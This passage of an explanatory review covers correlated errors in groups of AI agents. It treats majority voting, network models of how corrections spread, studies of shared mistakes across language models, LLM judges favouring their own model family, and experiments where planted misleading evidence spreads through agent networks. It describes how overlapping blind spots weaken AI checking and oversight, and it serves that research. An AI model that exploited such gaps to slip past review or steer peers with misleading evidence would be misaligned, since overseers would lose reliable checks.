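Ten agents whose errors have a correlation *r* of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent agents. Adding more agents of the same kind cannot raise this above 1/*r*, which is 2. But if five of the ten belong to another family whose errors are unrelated to those of the first, each group of five is equivalent to about 1.7 independent agents, and the ten together to about 3.3.

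The formula assumes that all agents are equally accurate, all pairs are equally correlated and every estimate has the same weight. It leaves out any bias that the agents share on every question, which averaging does not reduce. It also does not directly give the chance that a majority vote is right.

The classic result on majority voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters choose between two answers, and each is independently right with the same probability above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. When each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time in a group of 11 and about 98 percent of the time in a group of 101.

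Correlated errors remove much of this benefit. Suppose the agents answer independently on half of the questions and all give the same answer on the other half, where they are right 60 percent of the time. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.5. However many agents vote, the majority can't be right more than 80 percent of the time, because on half of the questions the vote is no more accurate than a single agent.

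The theorem also implies that adding agents makes a majority vote less accurate when each agent is usually wrong. If each agent is right 40 percent of the time, a majority vote of 11 agents is right about 25 percent of the time. When training has misled a model family on a question, adding members of that family makes the wrong answer more likely to win. An isolated cluster from one family can therefore look thoroughly checked because many agents agree, even though it has had little more than one check.

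### How long a correction takes to cross

In DeGroot's model of repeated averaging, less contact delays a correction without preventing it. Golub and Jackson (2011), in *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*, calculated how long the delay lasts. Take again two equal groups, A and B, whose members give 90 percent of their attention to their own group. After one round, the group averages are:

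new A = 0.9 × old A + 0.1 × old B

new B = 0.1 × old A + 0.9 × old B

Subtracting one line from the other gives a new gap of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the old one. After *t* rounds, the gap is 0.8ᵗ times its original size.

| Attention inside own group | Gap remaining after each round | Rounds until the gap halves |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 80% | 3.1 |
| 95% | 90% | 6.6 |
| 99% | 98% | 34.3 |

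For two equal groups, the factor in the middle column equals the assortativity coefficient *r*, so the ten-agent network with an *r* of 0.6 corresponds to the top row. The halving time rises steeply near complete separation. It increases by less than two rounds between 80 and 90 percent, but by 31 rounds between 90 and 99 percent.

Giving agents more ties does not help if the proportions stay the same. An agent with 18 ties inside its group and two outside gives outsiders the same weight as an agent with nine inside and one outside. In a companion paper, Golub and Jackson found that their theory accounts for more than half of the variation in how long averaging takes on real friendship networks.

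Agents accept some claims as soon as one neighbour passes them on. Golub and Jackson found that in large networks, homophily hardly slows such claims, as long as the groups keep some minimum of contact. How fast the claims spread depends mainly on how many ties agents have. A correction with an easily checked proof could spread this way, but so could a false rumour. Such a rumour might cross between groups much faster than a correction that agents accept only gradually.

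The delay can even turn a correct vote into a wrong one. Golub and Jackson show this for a population in which most agents start with the right answer, but the right answers are concentrated in a minority group. In an invented example, 60 percent of a large population belongs to the majority group, where 40 percent of agents start out right. In the minority group, 90 percent start out right. Overall, 60 percent of agents start out right, so an immediate vote would give the correct result.

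Now the agents talk. Majority members give only 4 percent of their attention to the minority, and minority members give only 6 percent to the majority. After one round, the average belief in the right answer is 0.42 in the majority group and 0.87 in the minority group. Every majority member now votes for the wrong answer, which wins with 60 percent of the vote. The right answer does not win again until the seventh round. A team of AI agents that discusses a question and then votes could therefore do worse after a short discussion than after a long one or none at all.

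### How limited contact can help

Talking within groups briefly hid the right answer in that example, but contact across a whole population can eliminate a right answer for good. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, imagines four medical researchers choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one that is better. They put the chance that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the two who put it above 0.5 try the new treatment, and by bad luck both get results that point slightly against it.

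If all four researchers see both results, their estimates fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. None of them tries the new treatment again, and since more work on the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one, they never discover the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been about 0.56 and she would have run another trial. With Zollman's numbers, two such unlucky results occur 16 percent of the time.

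Zollman then simulated larger groups in which agents repeatedly chose an option, observed the results and updated their beliefs. Agents arranged in a ring, each seeing only two neighbours' results, settled on the better option more often than agents that saw everyone's results, but took longer to do so. Among all possible networks of six agents, removing any one link would have split four of the five most reliable in two. These results support sparse contact rather than isolation, because a good minority answer has to survive early bad luck and later reach everyone else.

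*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) shows that the advantage of sparse networks does not hold up when the model's parameters change. This advantage also requires that agents stop learning about an option once they abandon it. An AI agent that can look up the answer to a factual question at any time is not limited in this way.

In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman found a similar trade-off in simulated agents that searched for good solutions to a complex problem and copied neighbours that had found better ones. Well-connected networks did better at first, but poorly connected ones eventually overtook them because they kept a greater variety of solutions. Reviewing research on people and AI agents in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) report that dense networks suit easy problems, where good solutions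 should spread fast, and sparse ones suit hard problems, where a group can get stuck on a mediocre solution.

However, clusters do not preserve every kind of diversity. In an experiment with 16-person networks, dense clustering led people to gather more varied information but propose less varied theories (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015, *Facts and Figuring*). In the model in *Testimonial Norms*, where scientists sometimes misunderstand one another, communities that talk mostly within their own field make discoveries faster but pass them on less accurately.

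A similar agent may also be a better source. Aybas and Jackson (2023), in *Social Learning, the Countervailing Effects of Homophily, and Assortativity Patterns in Networks*, point out that you learn more from someone's experience with an option the more they resemble you. But similar people may all have tried the same few options. In *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily* (2026), more homophily can help a group learn about a risky option only if each member observes enough others. If they observe too few, more homophily can push the group towards the safe option.

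Groups can also correct some of their errors without any outside contact. In an experiment by Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), Americans answered politically charged factual questions, such as how much unemployment had changed under Barack Obama. They saw the estimates of others in an all-Democrat or all-Republican group and could then revise their own. According to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019), individual estimates became 35 percent more accurate, and the two parties' estimates moved closer together although the parties had no contact.

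Averaging can have this effect if the more accurate members change their estimates less than the others do. Suppose the true value is 100 and three members say 50, 60 and 90. If the first two move halfway to the group's average of 67 and the third does not move, the average rises to 71. But averaging can't raise it above 90, the highest estimate, so it can't remove an error that all the members share.

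Members with too much influence can also spoil the effect. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, argues that social influence improves a group's average only if every member has the same number of connections. Otherwise the result depends on how accurate the best-connected members are. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, and argue that the outcome depends on the spread of the initial estimates as well as on the network. *Collective wisdom in polarized groups* finds that the benefit for polarized groups depends heavily on context.

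Agents rewarded for agreement would lack the reason to be accurate that people in the 2019 experiment had. Agents from one model family may also start with less varied estimates than people from one party, so they would have less to learn from one another.

### When distrust makes a split permanent

In the models by Golub and Jackson and by Zollman, disagreeing with a source does not make agents trust it less. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) adds this kind of distrust to Zollman's model. Its agents choose between action A, which succeeds half of the time, and action B, which succeeds slightly more often, but they do not know that B is better. Each agent keeps testing whichever action it thinks is better and honestly shares its results with every other agent.

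A listener doubts a result more the further its own belief is from the sender's. If *d* is the difference between the probabilities that the two give to B being better, the listener's confidence that the reported result really occurred is:

confidence = 1 − min(1, m × d) × (1 − P)

*P* is how likely the listener considered such a result before hearing the report, and *m* sets how quickly distrust grows with disagreement. If the two beliefs are identical, the listener accepts the report in full. Once *m* × *d* reaches 1, the listener's confidence in the result is just *P*, the same as before the report, so its belief does not change. With an *m* of 2, this happens when the two beliefs are at least 0.5 apart.

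Agents' beliefs can grow further apart even when they move in the same direction. In an example from O'Connor and Weatherall, one agent gives B a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.3. The first tests B, sees seven successes in ten trials, and raises its probability to 0.88. The second would have risen to 0.68 if it had fully trusted the result, but with an *m* of 2 it rises only to 0.45. The gap has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so the second agent will trust the next result even less. Once the gap exceeds 0.5, it will ignore the first agent's results. Because it prefers A, it also will not test B itself.

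Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, with groups of 2 to 20 agents, 50 percent of runs ended in a permanent split, 40 percent in agreement on the better action and 10 percent in agreement on the worse one. These shares depend on the chosen settings, and a single holdout was enough for a run to count as split. When *m* is 1, agents never completely ignore one another and always agree eventually, but they take two to three times as long on average as agents with full trust. A permanent split can occur only if agents stop listening completely once they disagree by a certain amount.

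More distrust also left more agents believing in the worse action. The effect was usually stronger when agents shifted their beliefs away from the evidence of those they distrusted, much as Caticha and colleagues' agents do with distrusted opinions. In terms of the three steps, the camps have perfect contact and outsiders have already found the error, but uptake is zero.

Distrust and network structure can reinforce each other in dividing agents. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) reports simulations of agents that cared only about accuracy. Social networks divided these agents, and so did a common way of judging how accurate sources are. The two amplified each other's effects, more so in larger networks.

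Still, agents can't trust everyone, because some sources are biased or careless. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest judging a source by whether its evidence persistently differs from most others' evidence, instead of whether it agrees with the listener. This would backfire if most of the agents ran on one model family and shared its errors, because an accurate agent from outside that family would be the one that differed. O'Connor and Weatherall also suggest having a neutral party review the evidence, because each camp may still listen to someone whose beliefs are closer to its own than the other camp's are. Among AI agents, the neutral party could be an agent that hasn't yet settled on an answer.

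### Working apart and then comparing

Separation can be useful if it ends at the right time. Take another invented example, in which two groups work on a yes-or-no question, and each would be right 60 percent of the time. If they stay in constant contact and always end up agreeing, suppose that they are still right 60 percent of the time. If they work apart and then compare answers, they can find out that they disagree. Let *v* be the chance that they then settle on the right answer, and *r* the correlation between the two groups' errors. Working apart changes their chance of being right by:

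gain = 0.48 × (1 − r) × (v − 0.5)

If the groups' errors are independent and they recognise the right answer 90 percent of the time, the gain from working apart is 19 percentage points. A correlation of 0.5 between their errors halves the gain. The gain is zero if the groups always make the same mistakes, because they then never disagree. It is also zero if they choose between their answers at random. Working apart makes results worse if they tend to pick the wrong answer, for example because the larger group always wins and is usually wrong.

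Separation followed by exchange therefore beats constant contact when three conditions hold: the groups can make different mistakes, early contact could wipe out a good answer, and the groups can recognise the better answer when they compare. If constant contact would raise accuracy above 60 percent, because the groups catch mistakes as they go, *v* has to be higher too. At 70 percent, for example, independent groups would have to pick the right answer in about 71 percent of their disagreements.

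Research on people gives this arrangement some support. Hemmatian and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Almaatouq and colleagues in which networks that gradually became denser could outperform any fixed network, because members explored independently before pooling their findings. They also cite work by Derex and Boyd showing that partly connected groups did better than fully connected ones at producing innovations that combined separately developed ideas.

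In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, however, the exchange has to begin before the groups' beliefs are so far apart that they ignore each other's evidence. Piao and colleagues likewise found that random pairing did little once their agents had formed camps. While the groups are apart, neither can catch the other's mistakes. That is acceptable when agents are drafting competing solutions, but dangerous when they are already acting on their answers.

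## Experiments on AI models checking their own and other models' errors

An outsider is a useful checker mainly because it makes different mistakes. Among people, separation makes this more likely, since two research teams that have never met have had different teachers and careers, even if they used the same textbooks. AI agents that have never exchanged a message may be running the same trained network, or networks that learned from the same text or the same older model. Keeping two clusters of agents apart therefore does not make their errors independent, which is the largest difference between groups of agents and groups of people.

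### Copying before any conversation

Two agents running on the same model share all of its weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Different models can start from the same base network, which developers then train further for different purposes. Even models from separate companies may share training data, since much of it comes from the same public web pages.

Developers can also train one model on another's outputs, which is called distillation. A "teacher" model answers many questions, and the developer adjusts a "student" model until it is likely to give similar answers. The student also learns the teacher's mistakes unless the developer filters them out. This copying happens before the student's first conversation, so a map of which agents consult one another cannot show it.

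A model's name sometimes shows its connection to another model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its larger R1 model. In other cases, only the errors suggest a connection. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22 percent of the test. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

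### How often models make the same mistakes

That pair is extreme, but nearly all pairs shared more errors than random guessing would produce. Kim and colleagues looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Pairs drawn from 71 models on the Helm leaderboard chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random picks among three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, pairs agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent for random picks.

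Other things being equal, models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the second leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often, six times the effect of a shared company. Picking the best model from each of two companies may therefore produce two checkers that miss many of the same errors.

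Accurate models also agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure that has the same form as the assortativity coefficient:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 70 percent of a set of four-option questions right. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both are right on 49 percent of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 3 percent, so they agree by chance on 52 percent. If they actually agree on 76 percent, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. The full version of the measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so a slight difference in preference does not count as complete disagreement.

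Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each one with similarly accurate models from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Comparing only models from different developers removes the effect of distillation within a company, but not the effect of training on a competitor's outputs.

### Shared blind spots or hard questions

Both research teams treated all questions as equally hard when they calculated chance agreement, which can make unrelated models look connected. Suppose every model gets the easier half of a test right and independently gets half of the harder questions wrong. Each model is then wrong on 25 percent of the test. If all questions were equally hard, two unrelated models would both be wrong on about 6.25 percent of them by chance, but in this example they are both wrong on about 12.5 percent.

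*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, February 2026) reanalysed the data from both leaderboards and estimated how hard each question was. Accounting for difficulty substantially reduced the unexplained similarity between models, and made it slightly negative for some pairs. But the difficulty estimates came from the models' own mistakes, so the method could not distinguish a hard question from a mistake that every model makes. When the sample included only OpenAI models, they appeared unrelated, and their similarity emerged only as other companies' models were added.

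An outside model that gets the same question wrong is a poor checker whatever the reason, so the reason matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If the models share the error because they share a source, a model with a different history may catch it. If the question is hard, the group needs a more skilled checker or new evidence.

Tieman and Markou (September 2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and accounted for wrong options that many models choose. For each pair, they used the other 36 models' answers to estimate how often two models that were both wrong would pick the same answer. Pairs still shared more errors than predicted. But the calculation used each model's overall error rate, so questions that were hard for every model could explain part of the excess.

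Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to find pairs of models with fewer shared errors without testing them on the same questions. They compressed pairs of models' answers to open-ended prompts, because two texts with patterns in common take up less space when compressed together. They then removed the part of the result due only to which characters the models used and how often. Among the pairs with the fewest patterns in common, the excess of shared errors was 48 percent lower than among those with the most. They found almost no such difference when they compared the answers' meanings. The link between compression and shared errors was modest (a rank correlation of −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning), and the researchers did not test whether teams chosen this way make fewer mistakes.

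Different models also make similar errors outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (May 2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 forecasting questions, so the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation between people's errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

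*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (July 2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that people had written independently failed on the same inputs far more often than expected. It also reports that Nogueira and colleagues tested code from twelve models on 224 problems. In their test, a majority vote among five models' programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs' errors had been independent.

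Even models of different designs may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with "decision models", which return only probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts. In the cases where one decision model, Jev, was most confident but disagreed with human graders, the language models gave the same verdict as Jev 96.0 percent of the time, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if their errors were independent. Some of these verdicts may not have been errors, because much of the grading was a matter of judgement and the models may have read the scales differently from the human graders.

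### Judges that favour their own family

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers. A judge that shares another model's errors scores that model too highly, because it will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B mark answers without an answer key. It marked 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51 percent against 41 percent). Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy.

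A judge may also prefer its own family's answers for reasons other than shared errors. Measuring this preference requires separating it from the quality of the answers. In *Who Judges Matters* (September 2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues had judges from four open-weight families compare answers from every pair of families. The table shows how often each family's answers won, with ties counted as half a win.

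| Family that wrote the answer | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Awuni and colleagues found that all four judges favoured their own family's answers more than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Without this comparison, Qwen seems strongly biased and Yi unbiased, because the other judges also rated Qwen's answers favourably and Yi's unfavourably. The preference remained after the researchers allowed for answer length, style and human ratings of quality.

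Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for their own family's text. They found that text more predictable, and allowing for this reduced the estimated preference by 61 percent. But in the voting games of Del Giudice and colleagues, such familiarity hardly affected whose votes agents copied. The judges had a bigger weakness for answer order than for family, and swapping two answers changed the winner in 55.4 percent of comparisons.

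The preference may not be universal. *Play Favorites* (August 2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave their own families higher scores than differences in quality explained, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

A judge can also choose its own wrong answer because it cannot tell which answer is right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (January 2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues separated this lack of skill from favouritism by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6 percent chance of being the better ones, only 4.9 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. When they repeated four earlier studies with this control, about half of the reported cases of self-preference were no longer statistically significant.

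### Checking one's own answers and other models' answers

A checker is often given only one answer and has to decide whether it is wrong. A model from another family may do this better because it has different blind spots, is more skilled, or has information that the model that wrote the answer lacked. Experiments often change more than one of these at once.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 open models solve problems and check solutions in nine tasks. They assumed that a model keeps producing solutions until the checker accepts one, and measured the improvement:

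gain = share of accepted solutions that are right − share of all solutions that are right

Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are right, and a checker accepts 54 of these and 16 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 77 percent of the accepted solutions are right, a gain of 17 points over accepting every solution. If the checker accepts 32 of the wrong ones instead, the gain is only 3 points.

Models gained least from checking their own solutions, somewhat more from checks by other models in the same family, and most from checks by models in other families. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves and from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Checkers also accepted more wrong solutions from models whose writing resembled their own.

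Differences in skill could account for part of this. A strong model that checks other families will often be checking weaker models, whose solutions have more room for improvement. A model that is right 90 percent of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points. Two of the strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, also checked their own work unprompted while solving, in 96 and 73 percent of their solutions, compared with 1 to 2 percent for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. That leaves fewer errors for the same model to find in a second check.

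The benefit of checking also depended on the task. It was larger for mathematics and for logic puzzles such as Sudoku, where a solution is often easier to check than to find. Checking a factual answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it, so a model that doesn't know the fact is less able to notice a mistake.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) controlled for skill more directly. Six small models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had given them. The researchers adjusted for how lenient each checker was overall and how easy each model's errors were to accept. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high as for other models' errors. A model that accepted half of other models' comparable errors would accept about 70 to 90 percent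 of its own.

A bias toward its own work cannot easily explain this, since the checker was not told whose answer it was judging. A model probably makes the same misreading twice. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, 79.0 percent of the new answers matched the earlier error or were compatible with it. After five rounds of using their own verdicts to revise their answers, the models had corrected only 1.5 to 5.9 percent of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

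Wrong answers about medical images may be especially hard for models to catch. Five models were 22 to 34 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer about a medical image than about a general image.

### A different reviewer or a better one

In reviews of longer work, the benefit of using a different model is harder to separate from the benefit of using a better one. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (October 2026), Song used 30 pieces of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Claude reviewed them again in a new session, and three models from other companies reviewed them too. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors a reviewer found with the share of its reported problems that were planted errors.

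| Reviewer | Overall F1 | Factual errors found | Inconsistencies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in a new session | 28.6% | 48% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 58% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 48% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 35% | 33% |

The overall difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 found more of the factual errors and inconsistencies, but Song did not test whether those differences could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 also saw the original request, while Claude saw only the work. On code, Claude's F1 was higher, at 40.7 percent against 37.2 percent. The weakest of the other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a lower overall score than Claude reviewing its own work, so being a different model did not make up for weaker skills.

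Combining reviews from different models produced a clearer gain. When the reviewers saw only the work, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7 percent. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found about 52 percent, which was not significantly less than the mixed pair found. Much of the gain could therefore come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

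The data may also be biased towards the outsiders, because Song's software matched reviews to the planted errors partly by comparing keywords in Korean, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English. Song also warns that the records of Claude's reviews are unverified, because no raw outputs survive.

Other experiments suggest that a model's skill at checking its own work partly carries over to checking other models' work. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (February 2026), models trained to check their own solutions also became better at checking those of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

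Models of similar size differ in how well they check their own answers. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (May 2026), Qwen-7B's checks of its own answers to science questions ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 89 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the smaller Qwen-1.5B. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B is about as large as Qwen-7B but was not strong at checking its own answers.

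### New evidence for the same model

A model can catch more of its own errors if the check requires it to do something new. Jin and colleagues designed such a check for medical images. The model first answers the question again without seeing its earlier answer. It then turns the difference between the two answers into a narrower question, such as whether a bright area is on the left or the right. A new session of the same model, which sees neither answer, looks at the image and answers only that question. The original answer is accepted only if this observation supports it. The method accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often than the best alternative that also hid the original answer from the model.

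A model checking office work can get new evidence from the source files. In *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, October 2026), a model made ten attempts at tasks such as writing reports or filling in spreadsheets, then checked them against the files. In one example, two attempts give a company's revenue as 100 million dollars, based on a draft report, and a third gives it as 120 million dollars, based on the final one. The model compares the conflicting figures and finds that the final report is the right source. It also looks separately for errors in what all three attempts agree on, and finds that the currency should be euros.

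Across five benchmarks, the finished work scored higher than a single attempt. The gain was 6.4 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the model only had to choose the best of the ten attempts, file access without the checking procedure produced about half of the improvement. The rest came from dividing the checks into two kinds and from written advice on common mistakes, such as a growth rate that covers the wrong years. A model can therefore be better at checking work than it was at producing it, without any change to its weights, if it has evidence to consult and guidance on where to look.

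On one benchmark with Claude, choosing among the attempts scored 6.1 points above their average when their answers differed, but only 0.6 points above it when all ten gave the same answer. Even among claims on which all ten attempts agreed, 34 percent were wrong. In about 70 percent of the shared errors that the checker did not correct, it had confirmed a correct intermediate result but missed a mistake in a later step. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used only one model at a time, so they did not test whether a checker from another model family would have found those mistakes.

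## Experiments on how errors spread and get corrected in groups of AI agents

When agents in a group read one another's messages and answer again, they can correct their mistakes or be misled into changing right answers. Final accuracy doesn't show how often each happens. If two groups start with the same accuracy, one that corrects ten answers and spoils nine ends up as accurate as one that corrects one and spoils none.

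### One agent with the right evidence

Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Circuits Behind Multi-Agent Echo Chambers*, counted wrong answers that became right separately from right answers that became wrong. In one test, one agent received a passage supporting the right answer, and the others shared a passage supporting a wrong one. All agents answered alone in the first round, then read one another's messages and answered again. They ran on the same small model, Gemma 3 4B, so they differed in what they had read but not in their training.

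With three agents, two rounds corrected 17.83 percent of wrong answers and made 1.50 percent of right answers wrong. With a third round, these rates rose to 43.50 percent and 21.50 percent. Whether the third round is worthwhile therefore depends on how many answers are wrong at the start. The table applies these rates to three hypothetical cases.

| Answers wrong at the start | Change in accuracy after two rounds | After three rounds |
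|---|---|---|
| 20% | +2.4 points | −8.5 points |
| 40% | +6.2 points | +4.5 points |
| 60% | +10.1 points | +17.5 points |

At these rates, the third round helps only if more than about 44 percent of answers are wrong to begin with. An operator would have to know roughly how often the agents are wrong before deciding how long they should talk.

Adding agents that shared the misleading passage made correction rarer. With five agents instead of three, the agents corrected only 7.50 percent of wrong answers in two rounds.

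Meng and colleagues also sent a single agent up to seven messages that all supported the same answer. Seven copies of one misleading message turned only 6.25 percent of the agent's right answers wrong. The figure rose to 73.19 percent with seven rewordings of the message, and to 95.14 percent with seven different pieces of misleading evidence from different senders. Rewordings were therefore almost as persuasive as new evidence, although exact copies had little effect. Agents that have read the same source will usually describe it in different words, so their agreement can be far more persuasive than their evidence justifies.

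Agents that received a message's facts and reasoning without its suggested answer were right 90.14 percent of the time, about as often as with the full message (89.65 percent). With only the suggested answer, they were right 52.22 percent of the time. An outsider's correction is therefore much more likely to work if it includes the evidence, but the same is true of a misleading message.

The "circuits" in the study's title are changes inside the model that reads a message. The researchers ran the model with and without the message, then copied some internal activations from the first run into the second. On questions about Wikipedia passages, copying the activations reproduced over 96 percent of the answer changes that the messages caused. On the task with the shared misleading passage, it reproduced only 1 to 16 percent, depending on the model, so the method explains much less about the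 echo chambers it was meant to trace.

### Why full connection helped three agents and hurt five

On the same task, Meng and colleagues compared three networks of Qwen3-8B agents. In the ring, each agent received one other agent's message. In the star, a central agent exchanged messages with all the others. The experiment had two rounds, so the agents exchanged messages only once.

| Network | Accuracy with three agents | Accuracy with five agents |
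|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears everyone | 73.25% | 51.58% |
| Ring | 67.17% | 58.33% |
| Star | 69.00% | 57.00% |

Counting the messages that each agent read suggests why the order reversed. Only one agent had the correct evidence, and the rest were misled.

| Network | Messages the informed agent read | Messages the misled agents read |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, three agents | 2 misleading | Each read 1 correct and 1 misleading |
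| Ring, three agents | 1 misleading | One read 1 correct, one read 1 misleading |
| Everyone, five agents | 4 misleading | Each read 1 correct and 3 misleading |
| Ring, five agents | 1 misleading | One read 1 correct, three read 1 misleading |

With three agents, both misled agents received the correct evidence when all agents were connected, but only one did in the ring. With five fully connected agents, every misled agent still received the correct evidence, but along with three misleading messages, and the informed agent had to resist four misleading messages. The ring protected the informed agent better, since it received only one misleading message, and one misled agent received the correct evidence with nothing to contradict it.

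But the ring corrected errors poorly. After one exchange, three of its four misled agents still had not read anything correct, and the five-agent ring was less accurate than any of the three-agent networks. The larger problem was probably that four of the five agents relied on the same bad source.

### Faster agreement and more confident mistakes

The agents in another experiment had no planted evidence. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had groups of seven judge 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had reviewed. Each agent saw the verdicts, confidence and reasons of two to six others, and the group had up to ten rounds to agree. A formula then set each agent's new verdict, where 1 means that the claim is false and 0 that it is true:

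score = [α × own confidence × own verdict + (1 − α) × sum of (neighbour's confidence × neighbour's verdict)] / [α × own confidence + (1 − α) × sum of neighbours' confidence]

The new verdict was "false" if the score was at least 0.5. The weight α determined how much an agent relied on itself.

With an α of 0.75, GPT-4o groups were right 79 percent of the time when each agent had two neighbours and 85 percent when it had six. The average time to agreement fell from 5.1 to 3.4 rounds. But denser networks also produced more wrong verdicts held with high confidence, especially when α was low. Such errors are hard to undo because the formula gives confident agents more influence on their neighbours.

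Agents with more neighbours were also easier to overrule. With an α of 0.75 and equal confidence, two opposing neighbours have a combined weight of 0.5 against the agent's own 0.75, so they cannot change its verdict through the formula. Six opposing neighbours have a combined weight of 1.5, which is enough to change it. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of more information with the effect of more pressure.

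Agents also conformed in a way the formula did not account for. Groups agreed fastest, or tied for fastest, when α was 1 and the formula ignored the neighbours. Each agent had still read its neighbours' reports before giving its own verdict, and this was apparently enough to make them agree.

Han and colleagues then put one agent, the hub, at the centre of a star network and let it decide for the group. A GPT-3.5 hub reached the same verdict as GPT-3.5 agents 81 percent of the time and as GPT-4o agents 69 percent of the time, although the GPT-4o agents were more accurate. The researchers call this a same-model bias, but it could also arise without bias, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The stronger agents did not make up for the weaker GPT-3.5 hub, which was right 77 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for a GPT-4o hub.

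### How many agents take up a false claim

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, estimated a reproduction number for unsupported claims. In epidemiology, this is the average number of people that one infected person infects. A claim tends to spread if the number is above 1 and to die out if it is below 1. Six agents running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, while Jamshidi introduced false claims.

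| Network | Reproduction number | Accuracy | Share of claims that were false and unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.86 | 84.2% | 9.1% |
| Everyone hears everyone | 1.13 | 80.8% | 12.6% |
| Scale-free | 1.21 | 79.5% | 13.9% |

In a scale-free network, a few agents have many ties and most have few, although a network of six agents can only roughly resemble one. Well-connected agents can also spread the truth. *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang, 2025) found that, in networks of 100 models, more models ended up truthful when the influential ones held correct documents.

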